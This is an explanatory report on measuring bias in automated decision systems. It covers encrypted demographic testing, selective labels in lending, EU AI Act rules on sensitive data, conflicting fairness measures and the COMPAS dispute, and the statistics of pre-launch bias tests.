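The researchers tried this on a large European job platform. The software processed 1.78 million applications in about 46 minutes, so computing time isn't a serious obstacle. But the trial couldn't show whether people would give their ethnicity or religion to an outside organisation, because the company simulated the third party internally and the test used only age and gender, which candidates had already provided. The design also depends on the employer and the third party not secretly combining their numbers.

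LinkedIn already uses a similar system on its products, but it estimates members' race instead of relying only on their survey answers. One team holds race probabilities based on members' surnames, locations and survey answers, and the product team holds the scores to be tested. The software matches the two encrypted tables and then deletes the member IDs. The first team adds up the encrypted scores, weighted by the race probabilities, without being able to read them, and the product team decrypts only the totals. As extra protection, the software randomly changes about 5 percent of the survey answers beforehand.

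Osoba and colleagues, who developed the system at LinkedIn, report low bias in the two ranking systems they tested. But encryption doesn't correct the guesses, so the weaknesses of weighting remain. The test also left out members in some US states because of local privacy laws, and the people it covered seemed to differ from the system's users as a whole. Both teams work for LinkedIn, so outsiders have to trust the company to follow its own procedure.

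### When outcomes are known only for some people

Even an operator that knows everyone's group learns the true outcome only for the people that the system, or an earlier process, selected. This is called the selective labels problem. For example, a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

Suppose a lender approves 400 of 1,000 applicants and 360 of them repay. A natural test for bias compares the share of good borrowers, meaning applicants who would repay, that the lender approves in each group. The lender approved 360 good borrowers, but it doesn't know how many of the 600 applicants it rejected would have repaid. If none would have, it approved 100 percent of the good borrowers. If all 600 would have, it approved 360 of 960, or 37.5 percent. When two groups have results like these, the gap between them could be as large as 62.5 points in either direction.

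Testing only the approved applicants can make a system look fairer than it is. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, studied real consumer loans and found that testing on funded applications alone understated the disparities. Another option is to train a model to predict the missing outcomes, which works if rejected applicants resemble approved ones with the same recorded traits. But a loan officer may have rejected someone for a reason that isn't in the file, and then the model will be wrong without any sign of it.

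The most reliable remedy is to approve some rejected applicants at random. If the lender approves 60 of the 600 rejected applicants this way and 42 repay, then about 420 of the 600 would probably have repaid. The lender's usual process therefore approves about 360 of 780 good borrowers, or 46 percent. Allowing for chance in a small sample, the range is roughly 42 to 51 percent, compared with 37.5 to 100 percent without the sample. Researchers call this exploration, and *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes a data-collection method based on it.

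In this example, the lender makes 18 bad loans, which also hurt the borrowers who default. A welfare agency can collect similar data by checking some people at random. Rotterdam's random checks found problems less than half as often as its training data suggested, so that data alone would have badly misled the city. Random checks put innocent people through an investigation, although targeted checks do too. In some areas, such as removing children from their families, random decisions would be indefensible.

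An operator can sometimes learn from existing variation in its decisions. Suppose the lender assigns applications at random to two loan officers. The strict one approves 40 in every 100, of whom 36 repay. The lenient one approves 70, of whom 58 repay. Because the assignment is random, both officers see similar applicants, so each 100 includes at least 58 good borrowers. It includes at most 88, if all 30 applicants the lenient officer rejected would have repaid. The strict officer therefore approves between 41 and 62 percent of good borrowers. This method costs nothing extra, but it requires enough cases per group and truly random assignment. If the lenient officer gets easier cases, the comparison is misleading.

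When none of this is possible, the tester should report the bounds, and can narrow them with stated assumptions. For example, if the lender is confident that between 50 and 90 percent of rejected applicants would have repaid, the share of good borrowers approved is between 40 and 55 percent. Readers who doubt the assumption can use the wider bounds. No method can fully establish what would have happened to a person under a different decision, because refusing someone a loan can itself damage their finances.

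### What EU law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, bans most uses of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not special categories, so an organisation can use them to test for bias under the ordinary rules for personal data. To use the special categories, it needs an exception, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

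The EU's 2024 AI Act permits some use of sensitive data for bias testing. The permission originally covered only "providers" (developers) of high-risk systems (van Bekkum, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, 2024), such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring (European Commission, *AI Act*). An employer that had bought a hiring tool could not rely on the permission. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) extended it to operators and to AI systems that aren't high-risk. The extension has been in force since 27 July 2026 (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*), although the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

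The permission, now in Article 4a, applies only where using the data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the six conditions, which in plainer words are:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
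- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The ban on sharing could complicate outside audits, because an auditor may have to give its test to the operator, or work under the operator's authority, and take away only totals. Operators don't have to use the permission, since Article 4a expressly creates no duty for them to look for bias. And because the permission covers AI systems and models, a scoring rule that staff wrote by hand, like DUO's, may fall outside it.

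It's less clear how far the permission covers systems already in use. Writing about an earlier draft, He and colleagues argued that the permission applied only to the data for training and testing a system, not to monitoring its live results. The final wording for operators has no such limit and mentions outputs that influence later inputs, so it seems to cover live systems. For developers of high-risk systems, the text still refers back to the Act's rules on datasets. The privacy rules may also change again, because a separate proposal to amend them was still pending in July, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

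### The privacy objection

Some privacy advocates think the amendment goes too far. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, lists sensitive data among the areas where the new law "weakens or complicates safeguards". The EU's data protection authorities were more accepting. Their joint opinion of January 2026 recommended that uses of this data be strictly necessary, clearly limited and well protected, the National Law Review reports.

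The worry is reasonable, because someone could use a list made to check for discrimination to discriminate instead. Osoba and colleagues accept that such data can leak, that organisations can later repurpose it, and that the people a test is meant to protect would suffer most. They note that the danger grows with the amount of data and how long an organisation keeps it.

They reply that without measurement, serious bias goes undetected. DUO, for example, held no data on students' origins, but its three neutral-looking criteria disadvantaged students with a non-European background for more than ten years. The agency scored over 350,000 students before the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation. The lack of data on origin did not protect these students, and it made the discrimination harder to prove.

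The reply justifies temporary access to the data, but not a permanent file on everyone's ethnicity. Statistics Netherlands already had the information it needed to expose the problem at DUO, so DUO never had to build an ethnicity database. Where an office like that can help, an operator will struggle to argue that collecting its own data is strictly necessary. Private companies can't get that help, so they have a stronger case for using the new permission, but there is also more reason to check that they delete the data afterwards.

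## Choosing a fairness measure when the measures conflict

Even with complete data on groups and outcomes, a tester has to decide what to compare. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures, and a system can pass one and badly fail another. In an invented example, a system assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and flags some of them. "True cases" are people for whom the predicted outcome is true, such as claimants who really have broken the rules.

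| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Caught (flagged, and a true case) | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Missed (a true case, but not flagged) | 200 | 80 |
| Correctly left alone | 300 | 720 |

The base rate is 50 percent in A and 20 percent in B.

### What each measure compares

Most group measures use one or more of these four rates:

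| Rate | Formula | Question it answers | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged / everyone | How often does the system flag people in this group? | 50% | 20% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | missed / true cases | How often does it miss a true case? | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | wrongly flagged / everyone who isn't a true case | How often does it flag someone who isn't a true case? | 40% | 10% |
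| Positive predictive value (PPV) | caught / flagged | How often is a flag correct? | 60% | 60% |

The measures require some of these rates to be equal across groups:

- **Demographic parity**, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates: P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B).
- **Equal opportunity** requires equal false negative rates, which is the same as catching true cases equally often: P(flagged | true case, A) = P(flagged | true case, B).
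- **Equalized odds** requires that and equal false positive rates: P(flagged | not a true case, A) = P(flagged | not a true case, B).
- **Predictive parity** requires equal positive predictive values: P(true case | flagged, A) = P(true case | flagged, B).

The system in the example satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails demographic parity and equalized odds, so its operator and its critics could both publish accurate figures and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is fair.

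According to Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, many legal and professional frameworks have adopted demographic parity because it needs no data on outcomes. The four-fifths rule, for example, is a loose version of it. But equal totals can hide unequal treatment. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the two biases cancel out.

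The term "equal opportunity" is confusing because it can refer to different error rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses it for equal false positive rates, because a flag in its examples means jail or a refused loan, and the people who deserve the better outcome are those who should not be flagged. An audit that reports equal opportunity should state which error it compared.

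Calibration, which the American health care software roughly achieved for costs, applies to scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. People with the same score must be equally likely to be true cases in both groups:

P(true case | score s, A) = P(true case | score s, B), for every score s

Suppose the system in the example gives each person an estimated risk and flags everyone at 50 percent or above:

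| Estimated risk | People in A | True cases in A | People in B | True cases in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 200 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 40% | 500 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 800 | 80 |

These scores are calibrated, and they also meet a stricter version of the definition, in which, for example, half the people with a score of 50 percent must be true cases. Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity. If the system flagged only people above 50 percent, its flags would be correct 75 percent of the time in A and 70 percent in B.

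The last two measures concern individuals. Individual fairness requires the system to treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y:

|score(x) − score(y)| ≤ distance(x, y)

The distance is a number that represents how different the two people are in ways that matter to the decision. Someone has to define it, and most of the disagreement about fairness ends up being about that definition. If the distance between two job applicants includes the prestige of their universities, their scores can differ widely and still satisfy the measure.

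Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have had the same chance of being flagged if they had belonged to the other group:

P(flagged if in A | this person's data) = P(flagged if in B | this person's data)

Testing this fully requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else, because belonging to another group might also have changed the person's income, neighbourhood or schooling. Changing only the group field in the data would miss any such effects. When Lighthouse Reports changed Rotterdam's data so that everyone had a child, it left their other traits the same, so it tested only the direct effect of that field. People can reasonably disagree about what the causal model should be. The dispute over conflicting measures has mostly been about the group measures, which don't need a causal model.

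### Why equal predictive values force unequal error rates

The gap in false positive rates in the example follows from the other figures. Take a group of N people with base rate p:

1. The group contains pN true cases, and the system catches (1 − FNR) × pN of them.
2. A share PPV of its flags are correct, so for each person it catches, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others.
3. It therefore wrongly flags pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV people.
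4. The group has (1 − p)N people who aren't true cases. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40 percent for A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 10 percent for B. Only the first factor differs between the groups, and it is four times as large for A, so A's false positive rate is also four times as high. The system flags more people in A because A has more true cases, and this produces more false positives among fewer innocent people.

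The operator could bring A's false positive rate down to 10 percent with a stricter threshold for A alone. If the system flags only the 200 people in A with a risk of 75 percent, it catches 150 true cases and wrongly flags 50 people. The false positive rates are now equal, and so are the selection rates, at 20 percent. But A's positive predictive value rises to 75 percent, and the system misses 70 percent of A's true cases, up from 40 percent. The system now satisfies demographic parity but no longer satisfies equal opportunity or predictive parity. It still fails equalized odds because the false negative rates now differ.

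*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this formula to prove that when base rates differ, a system with equal positive predictive values can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The exception is a system that never flags anyone wrongly, since both groups' false positive rates are then zero.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. They considered three conditions:

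- The scores are calibrated within each group, in the stricter sense.
- People who aren't true cases have the same average score in both groups.
- True cases have the same average score in both groups.

The scores in the example meet the first condition but not the others. The average score is about 47 percent in A and 15 percent in B for people who aren't true cases, and about 54 percent and 41 percent for true cases. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that all three conditions can hold at once only if the scores predict perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even with equal base rates, the easiest way to meet all three is to give everyone the same score, which is useless. The theorem also covers scores that people assign by hand, so replacing the software with caseworkers wouldn't avoid the conflict.

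Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a related reason. A group's selection rate is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same error rates, the difference between their selection rates is:

(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (1 − FNR − FPR)

A system can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if the groups' base rates are equal or it flags true cases and everyone else equally often, which is no better than choosing at random. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applications. About 33 percent of its older applicants and 10 percent of its younger ones would repay on time. In both age groups, the bank preselects 30 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who wouldn't. This satisfies both measures but doesn't help the bank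 identify who would repay. The researchers recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on demographic parity.

### The dispute over COMPAS

These theorems grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. US courts use it in decisions such as bail. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted anything above 4 as higher risk.

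| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend, but rated higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but rated low risk (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Rated higher risk, and reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) also reported the figures in the last row, which became the basis of the defence by Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and argues that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups. Other researchers found that the scores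 were calibrated by race.

Both sides calculated correctly. Putting the base rates, predictive values and false negative rates from the table into Chouldechova's formula gives false positive rates of about 44 and 23 percent, almost exactly what ProPublica found. With base rates this far apart and nearly equal predictive values, some large gap in error rates was inevitable. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at a cutoff of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cutoff that critics had called too low.

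Black defendants' longer records accounted for only part of the gap. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

She also calculated how the gap would affect sentences if judges punished people with higher-risk ratings more harshly. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups would be the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk rating added 10 months, Black defendants who wouldn't have reoffended would serve about 2.2 months more on average than white defendants who wouldn't have. This harm can occur even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

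Chouldechova describes three ways to trade the measures off, which are to let the false negative rates, the false positive rates, or the predictive values differ. For COMPAS, the first option would mean missing around 70 percent of the Black defendants who go on to reoffend. She thinks the third may be best in at least some cases, because the first two reduce harm to one set of people, such as those who don't reoffend, but may increase it for another.

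COMPAS scores were calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 percent of the time. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, avoid this problem by using separate tools for men and women, which means using a protected trait to make the predictions fairer.

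### Why a longer checklist doesn't settle it

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist can certify fairness, so a system should not be approved as fair just because it passes many measures. Many fairness criteria compare one average between two groups, such as the share of people above a given threshold. Two groups' data can differ in an unlimited number of ways, and a finite list checks only some of them. So if the groups differ at all, some criterion outside the list will detect a difference. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

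Corbett-Davies and Goel describe how a bank with calibrated risk scores could still treat applicants unfairly. In their example, the bank refuses loans to anyone with more than a 15 percent risk of default. In a mostly Black neighbourhood, half the applicants have a 5 percent risk and half have a 35 percent risk. The bank ignores their incomes and credit histories, gives everyone there the neighbourhood average of 20 percent, and refuses them all. Its scores are calibrated, because 20 percent of the people with that score would default whatever their race, so the bank would pass an audit that checked only calibration. But it has turned away every applicant whose 5 percent risk met its own standard. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by area.

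The theorem matters less in practice than its name suggests, because any difference between the groups' data fails some criterion, and many such differences wouldn't concern anyone. The remaining gap can also be tiny. In the researchers' test on COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after the two best criteria were applied, although these were mathematical constructions chosen to capture as much variation in the data as possible, not measures an auditor would normally use. The theorem also doesn't cover individual or counterfactual fairness. It still means that an operator shouldn't present a completed checklist as proof of fairness.

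Matsui Smola and Smola also generalised the older results. They sorted the group measures into three families: equal scores overall, equal scores among people with the same outcome, and scores that mean the same thing in both groups. When base rates differ, no useful score can satisfy any two of the three exactly, unless it predicts perfectly.

### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems rule out exact equality on several measures at once, but they don't show that improving one measure always makes another worse. Suppose better records allow the system in the example to catch 400 true cases among its 500 flags in A and 160 among its 200 flags in B. In both groups, the false negative rate falls to 20 percent and the positive predictive value rises to 80 percent. The false positive rate falls from 40 to 20 percent in A and from 10 to 5 percent in B. The gap in false positive rates halves,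 and no measure gets worse for either group. Before blaming a gap on the theorems, an operator should show that its system is as accurate as it could reasonably be.

Operators also rarely need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) searched all the possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value for ones in which each rate differed by at most 5 percentage points between groups. They found many as long as the groups' base rates were less than about 20 points apart. Such combinations were more common when base rates were near 50 percent and when predictions were more accurate.

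They then tried this on five real datasets covering school exams, loans, diabetes and US census data. These gave 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected or sensitive trait. For each one, the researchers asked whether there was any group of people the system could select that would keep all three rates close, with up to 70 percent of the selections being correct. Only three of the 32 had no solution at any size of selection. Some examples:

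| Outcome | Base rates | Sizes of selection that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women 21%, men 24% | All |
| Long travel time, New York | Four racial groups, 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% of people |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Women 90%, men 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, Ukraine | Rural 27%, urban 9% | None |

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites this work to argue that the impossibility results often overstate the trade-offs in practice. That seems right when base rates differ modestly. But the search used the true outcomes to choose whom to select, and a real system doesn't have them. Bell and colleagues showed that a suitable selection usually exists, but not how to train a model that finds it. However, they cite earlier work on four public policy problems, in which researchers built models that equalised false negative rates with almost no loss of predictive value.

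A small gap in percentage points can also be a large one in relative terms. If the system in the example flags only people above 50 percent in both groups, the rates come much closer together:

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| False negative rate | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

This nearly meets Bell and colleagues' 5-point standard. But the system now misses about two-thirds of true cases, and an innocent person in A is still 2.7 times as likely to be flagged as one in B. The false positive rates are close mainly because the system flags few people. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios because differences can hide disproportionate harm when rates are low. But ratios can make a trivial difference look large. A rate of 0.2 percent is twice a rate of 0.1 percent, but hardly anyone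 would notice the difference. A tester should report both the difference and the ratio.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which is consistent with these findings. It shows that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These requirements can be fairly loose when the tolerance is 5 points, and they tighten only as the tolerance shrinks towards zero.

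Matsui Smola and Smola put a figure on the trade-off between demographic parity and equalized odds. Call the share of true cases the system flags, minus the share of other people it flags, its usefulness. Then:

gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × usefulness

A system that catches 60 percent of true cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of other people has a usefulness of 50 points. The two gaps must then add up to at least 15 points if base rates are 30 points apart, but only to at least 2 points if base rates are 4 points apart. An auditor should therefore look up the base rates before deciding how large a gap to accept.

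### Whether a gap in error rates is evidence of bias

Corbett-Davies and Goel think error rates are a poor test for discrimination. They prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. The system in the example does this, since its scores are accurate and it flags anyone in either group with a risk of 50 percent or more. The false positive rates still differ because the risks are spread differently. Group A has 300 people at the threshold, while most people in group B are far below it.

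A stricter threshold for A would equalise the false positive rates, but it would leave 300 people in A with a 50 percent risk unflagged while still flagging 100 people in B with the same risk. Economists call the underlying problem infra-marginality. Error rates average over everyone in a group, but you have to look at people near the threshold to tell whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard.

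The researchers estimated the effect with the Broward County data, where police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants for violent offences. They assumed the best policy was to detain everyone with at least a 25 percent risk. The best way to equalise false positive rates would then be to use a threshold of 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. Courts would detain some lower-risk white defendants and release some higher-risk Black defendants. If the victims of violent crime mostly live in the same communities as the offenders, this could harm Black communities too.

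False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. In the same data, Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants worse by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same averaged score. The false positive rates became equal once the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random. The rate for Black defendants could also fall if police started arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and courts released them before trial. In the two-group example, adding 500 such people to A would leave the group worse off but cut its false positive rate from 40 to 20 percent, because the same 200 wrongly flagged people would be counted out of 1,000 instead of 500.

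This critique shows that a gap in error rates doesn't prove that anyone applied a different standard, but the gap can still be harmful. An innocent person in A has a 40 percent chance of being flagged, even if the high risks of others in the group explain why. Error rates show how the burden of mistakes is distributed, so they are worth measuring even when they can't establish who is to blame.

The critique also depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates. A single threshold is only as fair as the scores it applies to, as the redlining example shows. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, a more accurate system has less of a problem with infra-marginality. So a more accurate system reduces both the gap in error rates and the disagreement over how to interpret it.

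Sometimes the operator can't improve prediction for one group. In the example, the lowest possible overall error rate with the existing scores is 40 percent in A and 16 percent in B, because so many people in A have risks near 50 percent. The operator could equalize these rates only by making more mistakes in B, which would help nobody. Than proved more generally that if outcomes are inherently harder to predict for one group, a rule can't have both equal error costs and the lowest possible overall cost.

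### When the recorded base rates are wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the records show who the true cases are. For COMPAS, the true outcome is committing another crime, but the data contain only the crimes that police found out about. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in another, the groups' base rates will look further apart or closer together than they are.

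This can make an unequal system look equal. Suppose investigators in the example recorded only half of the true cases in B, so that B really has 400. Of the 200 they missed, 40 are among the 80 people the system seemed to have flagged wrongly, and 160 are among those it left alone. The real figures for B are then quite different:

| | B as recorded | B in reality | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 40% | 50% |
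| False positive rate | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 80% | 60% |

Equal opportunity and predictive parity both seemed to hold, and neither does. No calculation on the recorded data would reveal this.

The people preparing the data can also make mistakes. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica misapplied a cutoff date and included too many reoffenders in its dataset. The overall rate of reoffending was 36.2 percent, not 45.1 percent. The mistake affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held. The journalists had already defended other data choices in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*.

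Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting outcomes that are less prone to this kind of error, such as arrests for violent crimes instead of minor drug offences. For fraud, random checks give a better estimate of each group's base rate than past investigations do. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it ignores outcomes, but that also makes it impossible to tell whether a difference is justified. An operator that uses a gap in base rates to defend unequal results should have to show where those rates came from.

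### Choosing by who bears the error

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately don't recommend a measure, and mathematics alone can't choose one. A practical approach is to ask what a wrong decision does to people, and to compare the groups first on the error that hurts them most. The operator also has to decide how bad each error is. For a person with risk r, flagging does harm if they aren't a true case, and not flagging does harm if they are. Expected harm is lowest if the system flags people when:

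r ≥ harm of a wrong flag / (harm of a wrong flag + harm of a missed case)

This simplifies a formula in Corbett-Davies and Goel. They note that it assumes errors harm everyone equally, and that a different threshold might be justified if, for example, a wrong decision does more damage in one community than in another. Before seeing any results, and ideally after consulting the people affected, the operator should write down the weights, the main measure and the largest acceptable gap. Otherwise it can pick a measure that its system happens to pass.

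**A fraud check.** An innocent claimant bears the cost of a wrong flag, which may be an intrusive investigation or a suspended benefit. A missed case costs the public some money. The main measure should therefore be the false positive rate, the chance that an innocent person faces an investigation. Amsterdam had to make this kind of choice for its welfare pilot. Suppose the operator decides that one wrongful investigation is as bad as two missed cases. The threshold should then be 2/3, or 67 percent. The example allows three options:

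| Rule | Wrongly flagged, A | Wrongly flagged, B | Missed, A | Missed, B | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 50% or above | 200 (40%) | 80 (10%) | 200 | 80 | 840 |
| Stricter threshold for A only | 50 (10%) | 80 (10%) | 350 | 80 | 690 |
| Flag at 67% or above | 50 (10%) | 30 (4%) | 350 | 130 | 640 |

Total harm counts each wrongful flag as 2 and each missed case as 1. The 67 percent threshold causes the least total harm but leaves a gap of 6 points. The second option removes the gap, but it would wrongly flag another 50 people in B, and setting thresholds by a protected trait would probably be direct discrimination. If 6 points is too much, the operator should look for better information about people in A or consider whether it needs a risk score at all. It should also compare selection rates, because its records of who was innocent may be unreliable.

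For a **loan**, "flagged" means approved, and a true case is someone who would repay. The most obvious victim is a reliable borrower who is refused, so the main measure should be equal opportunity. The system in the example refuses 40 percent of reliable borrowers in each group, so it passes. The stricter threshold for A, which protected innocent people from investigation, would do serious damage here because it would raise the refusal rate for reliable borrowers in A to 70 percent.

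A bad loan also hurts the borrower, who may face fees and a damaged credit record. Among people who wouldn't repay, the system gives loans to 40 percent in A and 10 percent in B, so equal access to credit comes with more harmful lending in A. The lender should therefore report this false positive rate as a second measure. A real lender would require a much higher chance of repayment than 50 percent. The biggest practical problem is that lenders don't know which rejected applicants would have repaid, so they may have to report bounds or approve a small random sample of them. Checking whether the lender uses individual financial information, rather than just neighbourhood averages, would help catch redlining that the available outcomes can't reveal.

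In medical referrals, a false negative means that an ill patient goes without care, while a false positive usually means an unnecessary appointment. The main measure should therefore be the false negative rate, and the label should reflect actual illness as closely as possible, rather than medical costs.

If missing an ill patient is four times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold should be 1/5, or 20 percent. In the example, the system would then refer everyone in A and 200 people in B. It would miss no ill patients in A but 40 percent of those in B, because B's other 80 ill patients are among 800 people with a risk of 10 percent. Referring all 800 would take 720 unnecessary appointments, or nine for each ill patient found, and the operator said finding one was worth only four. A cheap second test that could separate those 800 people by risk would be better. If the test put all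 80 ill patients in a group of 300, each person in that group would have a risk of about 27 percent, and the hospital could refer all 300 under its existing threshold.

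## Testing for bias before launch

Once an operator has chosen a measure, it can test the system before anyone's job, loan or benefit depends on the result. The test has five steps:

1. Write down the measure, the groups and the largest acceptable gap.
2. Collect test cases that resemble the people the system will meet.
3. Run the system and calculate each group's rates.
4. Judge whether any gap is large enough to matter and whether chance could explain it.
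5. Repeat the comparison for each job, office or other setting, and for combinations of traits.

Test cases should be ones the developers didn't use for training, since a system usually does better on cases it has already learned from. An employer should test a system on its own past applicants where it can, because a vendor's results from other customers may not apply to them. Test data drawn from the same source as the training data can also have the same gaps. Rotterdam's training data included very few young claimants, so a test on a sample of the same files would have revealed little about them.

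Before launch, nobody knows which applicants would have done well in a job, so hiring tests usually compare selection rates.

### Judging size and chance

Suppose a hiring tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80, so the tool just passes the four-fifths rule for adverse impact, the usual term for disparate impact in US hiring. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

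The rule may soon lose some of its official backing. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that withdrawal wouldn't change how other agencies apply them. Testers can keep using the rule's arithmetic even if the EEOC withdraws the guidelines.

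The ratio measures the size of the gap. To judge chance, testers commonly use the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by the amount of random variation to expect if the tool treated both groups alike:

pooled rate = (50 + 40) / 200 = 0.45

z = (0.50 − 0.40) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.10 / 0.0704 ≈ 1.42

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which happens only 5 percent of the time when there is no real difference. A z at least as far from zero as 1.42 happens about 16 percent of the time, so chance could explain this gap. That doesn't show the tool is fair, because the results are consistent with anything from women being 4 points ahead of men to 24 points behind.

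The ratio and the z-test can each mislead when used alone. If a tool's true pass rate is 50 percent for both groups and the tester has only 20 people in each, the ratio will fall below 0.80 by chance about 46 percent of the time. With 100,000 people in each group, pass rates of 50 and 49 percent give a z of about 4.5, although the ratio is 0.98 and few people would call the gap serious.

The four-fifths rule also works better for hiring than for deciding whom to investigate. Suppose a fraud check flags 4 percent of group A and 8 percent of group B. If the tester counts not being flagged as the good outcome, the rates are 96 and 92 percent and their ratio is 0.96, well above the 0.8 the rule requires. Yet people in B are twice as likely to be investigated. When a flag does harm, the tester should compare the flagging rates directly.

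### How many people a test needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists. With 100 men and 100 women, a test has only about a 29 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 50 and 40 percent. To raise the chance to 80 percent, the tester needs roughly:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.10² ≈ 385

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power.

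Testers need data on many more people when selection rates are lower. If a tool passes 10 percent of men and 8 percent of women, the ratio is still 0.80, but the tester needs about 3,200 people in each group. Comparing error rates also takes more data, because each rate is calculated from only part of the group. If 20 percent of people are true cases, a test of false negative rates needs about 1,925 people in each group to include 385 true cases.

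For small groups, the test can miss large gaps. Suppose a tool passes 500 of 1,000 majority applicants and 10 of 30 minority applicants. The impact ratio is 0.67, but z is only about 1.8. The gap would be significant only if the tool passed 9 or fewer of the 30 minority applicants.

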